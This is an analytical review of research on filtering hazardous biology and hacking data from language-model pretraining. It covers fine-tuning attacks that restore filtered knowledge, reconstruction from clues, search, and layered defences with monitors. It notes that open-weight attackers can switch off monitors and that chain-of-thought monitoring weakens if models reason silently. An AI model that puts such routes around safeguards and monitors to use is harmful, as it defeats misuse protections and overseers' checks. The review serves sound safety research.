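For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token filtering, and both figures grew with model size. The token-filtering figure is less certain because it appears to be extrapolated from a trend line. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about (1,800 / 61)² ≈ 870 times the compute of the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore implies a comparison model smaller than any in the series. The exam results don't depend on extrapolation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the correctness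 of their open answers fell by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures).

One version of token filtering replaces medical words with a placeholder, while another lets the model read them as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Rathi and Radford, citing *Connecting the Dots*, suspected that the second version might still let a model form useful representations of medicine. With placeholders, restoring the medical ability of the 1.8-billion-weight model took about 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard unlearning method. It took only 3 times as much if the model had read the words. Merely reading them therefore seems to have left the model better prepared to learn medicine, which is different from inferring medical facts.

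### How long does the ignorance last?

The attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as in pretraining, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

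Other results suggest that filtering alone leaves much room for improvement. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a pretraining corpus and, while training a model on the rest, added steps that made it worse at medical text. With a billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a merely filtered one to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering is relatively easy to reverse in models trained on protein sequences rather than text.

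Rathi and Radford found that filtering slowed learning more in larger models, but that undoing it with fine-tuning took a smaller share of the original training compute. An attacker who steals or downloads a very large filtered model may therefore need relatively little compute to recover the knowledge.

In all of these cases, the attacker supplies the missing text, so the model doesn't reconstruct it. This distinction matters because people on both sides of the debate cite fine-tuning results as if they showed what a model can infer without being given the text.

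### Why these are weak tests of reconstruction

A topic filter meant to hide Mary's native language might remove everything about French literature, including the interview, the catalogue entry and any letter that mentions her books. If the model then fails to answer "French", we learn that the filter worked, but not whether the model could have inferred the answer from the clues it removed.

The two versions of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* come closest to separating the facts from the clues. The strong version deleted every document that the vocabulary list caught, which was 9.36% of documents in the last 50 billion tokens. The weak version used a classifier to readmit nearly half of these, so it deleted only 4.96%. The readmitted documents use the topic's terms but don't deal with its hazardous part, so they are likely to contain clues. According to EleutherAI, the model with the strong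 filter scored slightly lower on WMDP. The readmitted documents may therefore have helped the model with the weak filter a little, either by providing clues or by stating hazardous facts that the classifier missed.

Average accuracy is also too coarse a measure. The stricter multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so the standard error of a score near chance is about

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

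A model that reconstructed 2% of the answers and guessed the rest would score only 0.02 × 0.75 = 1.5 percentage points above chance, too little to distinguish from luck. That would be negligible for trivia, but reconstructing one missing step in a dangerous procedure could matter more than the other 867 answers.

A higher score also does not prove that a model has gained knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added papers rewritten with deliberately false content to the filtered models' training data, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further. This often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions.

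The models are also small, and O'Brien and colleagues say theirs can't compete even with other open models of similar size. None of the three studies let a model reason at length before answering the benchmark questions. Evidence from larger models is scarce because companies publish little. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large developers are too secretive for outsiders to know what they do.

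A recent exception, concerning hacking, is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed cyber-related training data while keeping general coding skills. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still beat its predecessor.

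This very capable model may have learned plenty about hacking from its pretraining corpus, rather than rebuilding what the filter took away. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the data from mid-training, a late stage of training on selected text, and from reinforcement learning. Finding vulnerabilities also draws heavily on the coding skills that Moonshot chose to keep, and nobody has independently verified the scores.

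### Four claims about filtering

People draw very different conclusions about filtering from the experiments on fictional facts. The table shows which of four such conclusions depend on the assumption that pretraining works like fine-tuning.

| Claim | Main evidence | Needs the step from fine-tuning to pretraining? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can infer facts that no document states | Hidden cities; real two-hop questions answered by OLMo 7B | No | Yes |
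| Models can't combine fictional facts, so filtering is safe | Chance scores on the birthplace of Russ's spouse | Yes | No |
| Models can identify hidden cities, so filtering is futile | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning or search can restore what the weights lack | Open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues; two-hop questions with a chain of thought | Not for search; partly for reasoning | Yes for search; for reasoning, only if the premises remain |

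**Models can infer unstated facts.** One sound example is enough to establish this, whether or not it comes from fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning experiment, GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances alone. After ordinary pretraining, OLMo 7B inferred the answers to a few real two-hop questions. These examples don't establish how often models do this or whether they can infer whole procedures.

**Failure with fictional facts doesn't show that filtering is safe**, and wouldn't even if fine-tuning were a perfect model of pretraining. The models that failed did well once they could write out the intermediate step, and Llama sometimes combined a fictional fact with a real one even without writing out that step. A model trained on a filtered corpus has learned many real facts, so the second case is closer to its situation. The filtered models themselves provide better evidence for filtering, because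 their chance-level scores don't involve fictional facts.

**Success with hidden cities doesn't show that filtering is futile.** That conclusion also requires that the result carries over to pretraining, that enough clues survive the filter, and that the model recovers enough of the topic to be useful. The last two were not in doubt for City 50337, a famous place with thousands of clues under a single label. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not score above chance, even though their training data still included a great deal of general science. This is direct evidence that models can't easily rebuild a filtered topic from the rest of a corpus, though only for small models that answer immediately. Filtering may still fail if a developer deletes only the explicit statements about a named person or substance and leaves thousands of other documents about it, because this recreates the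 conditions under which GPT-3.5 succeeded.

**Search can restore missing knowledge, and written reasoning sometimes can.** The evidence for search is direct, because it comes from models pretrained on filtered text. But the test was easy, because each prompt contained the one abstract that held the answer, and the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had that abstract. In a real search, a model also has to find the right text and recognise it among misleading results.

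Written reasoning, by contrast, adds no outside information and only helps a model use what it already has. It helps large models with real facts too, so the basic ability doesn't depend on fine-tuning. But if the filter has removed one of the necessary facts, the model may have nothing to combine. It is an open question how much long reasoning would help a model trained on a filtered corpus.

### Would better reasoners defeat filtering?

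Critics of filtering point out that someone had to work out every hazardous fact without reading it first. A model that keeps the underlying science and reasons well enough could in principle do the same. The developer can't remove that ability without also ruining the model for legitimate research, which relies on the same knowledge and skill. Users could also describe the effect they want without naming the filtered topic. The benchmarks don't test for either possibility.

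I find this convincing as a statement about some limit of ability, but it doesn't tell us where current models stand.

The argument applies best to conclusions that follow from textbook knowledge, and least to those that people reached by trial and error, where the missing fact is an experimental result. None of the filtering studies estimates how much of a hazardous topic falls into each category.

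O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits this distinction. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make models safer, and O'Brien's team wanted to explain why biology was different. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from only a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. A fact that a model could infer from thousands of ordinary documents would not meet this condition, even if only a few documents state it.

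The trend with model size is also inconclusive. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a topic from the few fragments that slip through a filter. They note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from an English corpus, apparently because the documents contained occasional French phrases. Learning of this kind would look like reconstruction from the outside, although the model had learned from text the filter missed.

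Critics of filtering have a simpler argument when a model can search for hazardous information that was filtered from its training data. The developer then has to train the model not to look it up or monitor its use of tools, and if those measures worked perfectly, the filter would be unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model adds little. This reply was more persuasive when models mainly answered questions, because an agent that can search, read and carry out long tasks may help its user a great deal with information the user could also have found.

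Defenders don't claim that filtering is sufficient. They argue that it raises the cost of misuse and works as one layer among several. The value of a second layer depends on how often it fails in the cases where the first has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor fails | filter fails).

If two defences each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. With open weights the failures are not independent, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can also switch off the monitor. In *Deep Ignorance*, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put the relevant text in the prompt. With a closed model, the developer keeps control of the monitor, so each defence can stop attacks that the other misses.

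How much a broad filter reduces a model's usefulness is also in dispute. Critics say that narrow filters achieve little and that broad ones would make models much less useful to scientists. The small effect that Chen and colleagues measured fits the claim about narrow filters, but O'Brien and colleagues obtained a large effect with little damage to general biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but hard to apply to large datasets because of its cost, its errors and its effect on data quality. A developer could offer the filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted researchers, which would reduce the harm to science.

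Rathi and Radford add that the critics' point can also favor filtering. If a filtered model has to reason its way to the missing knowledge, it will probably need a long chain of thought, which gives a monitor much more to inspect than a short answer from memory. Models from 2024 support this argument, since they did poorly on two-hop questions when they couldn't write out their reasoning. The benefit will shrink if newer models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
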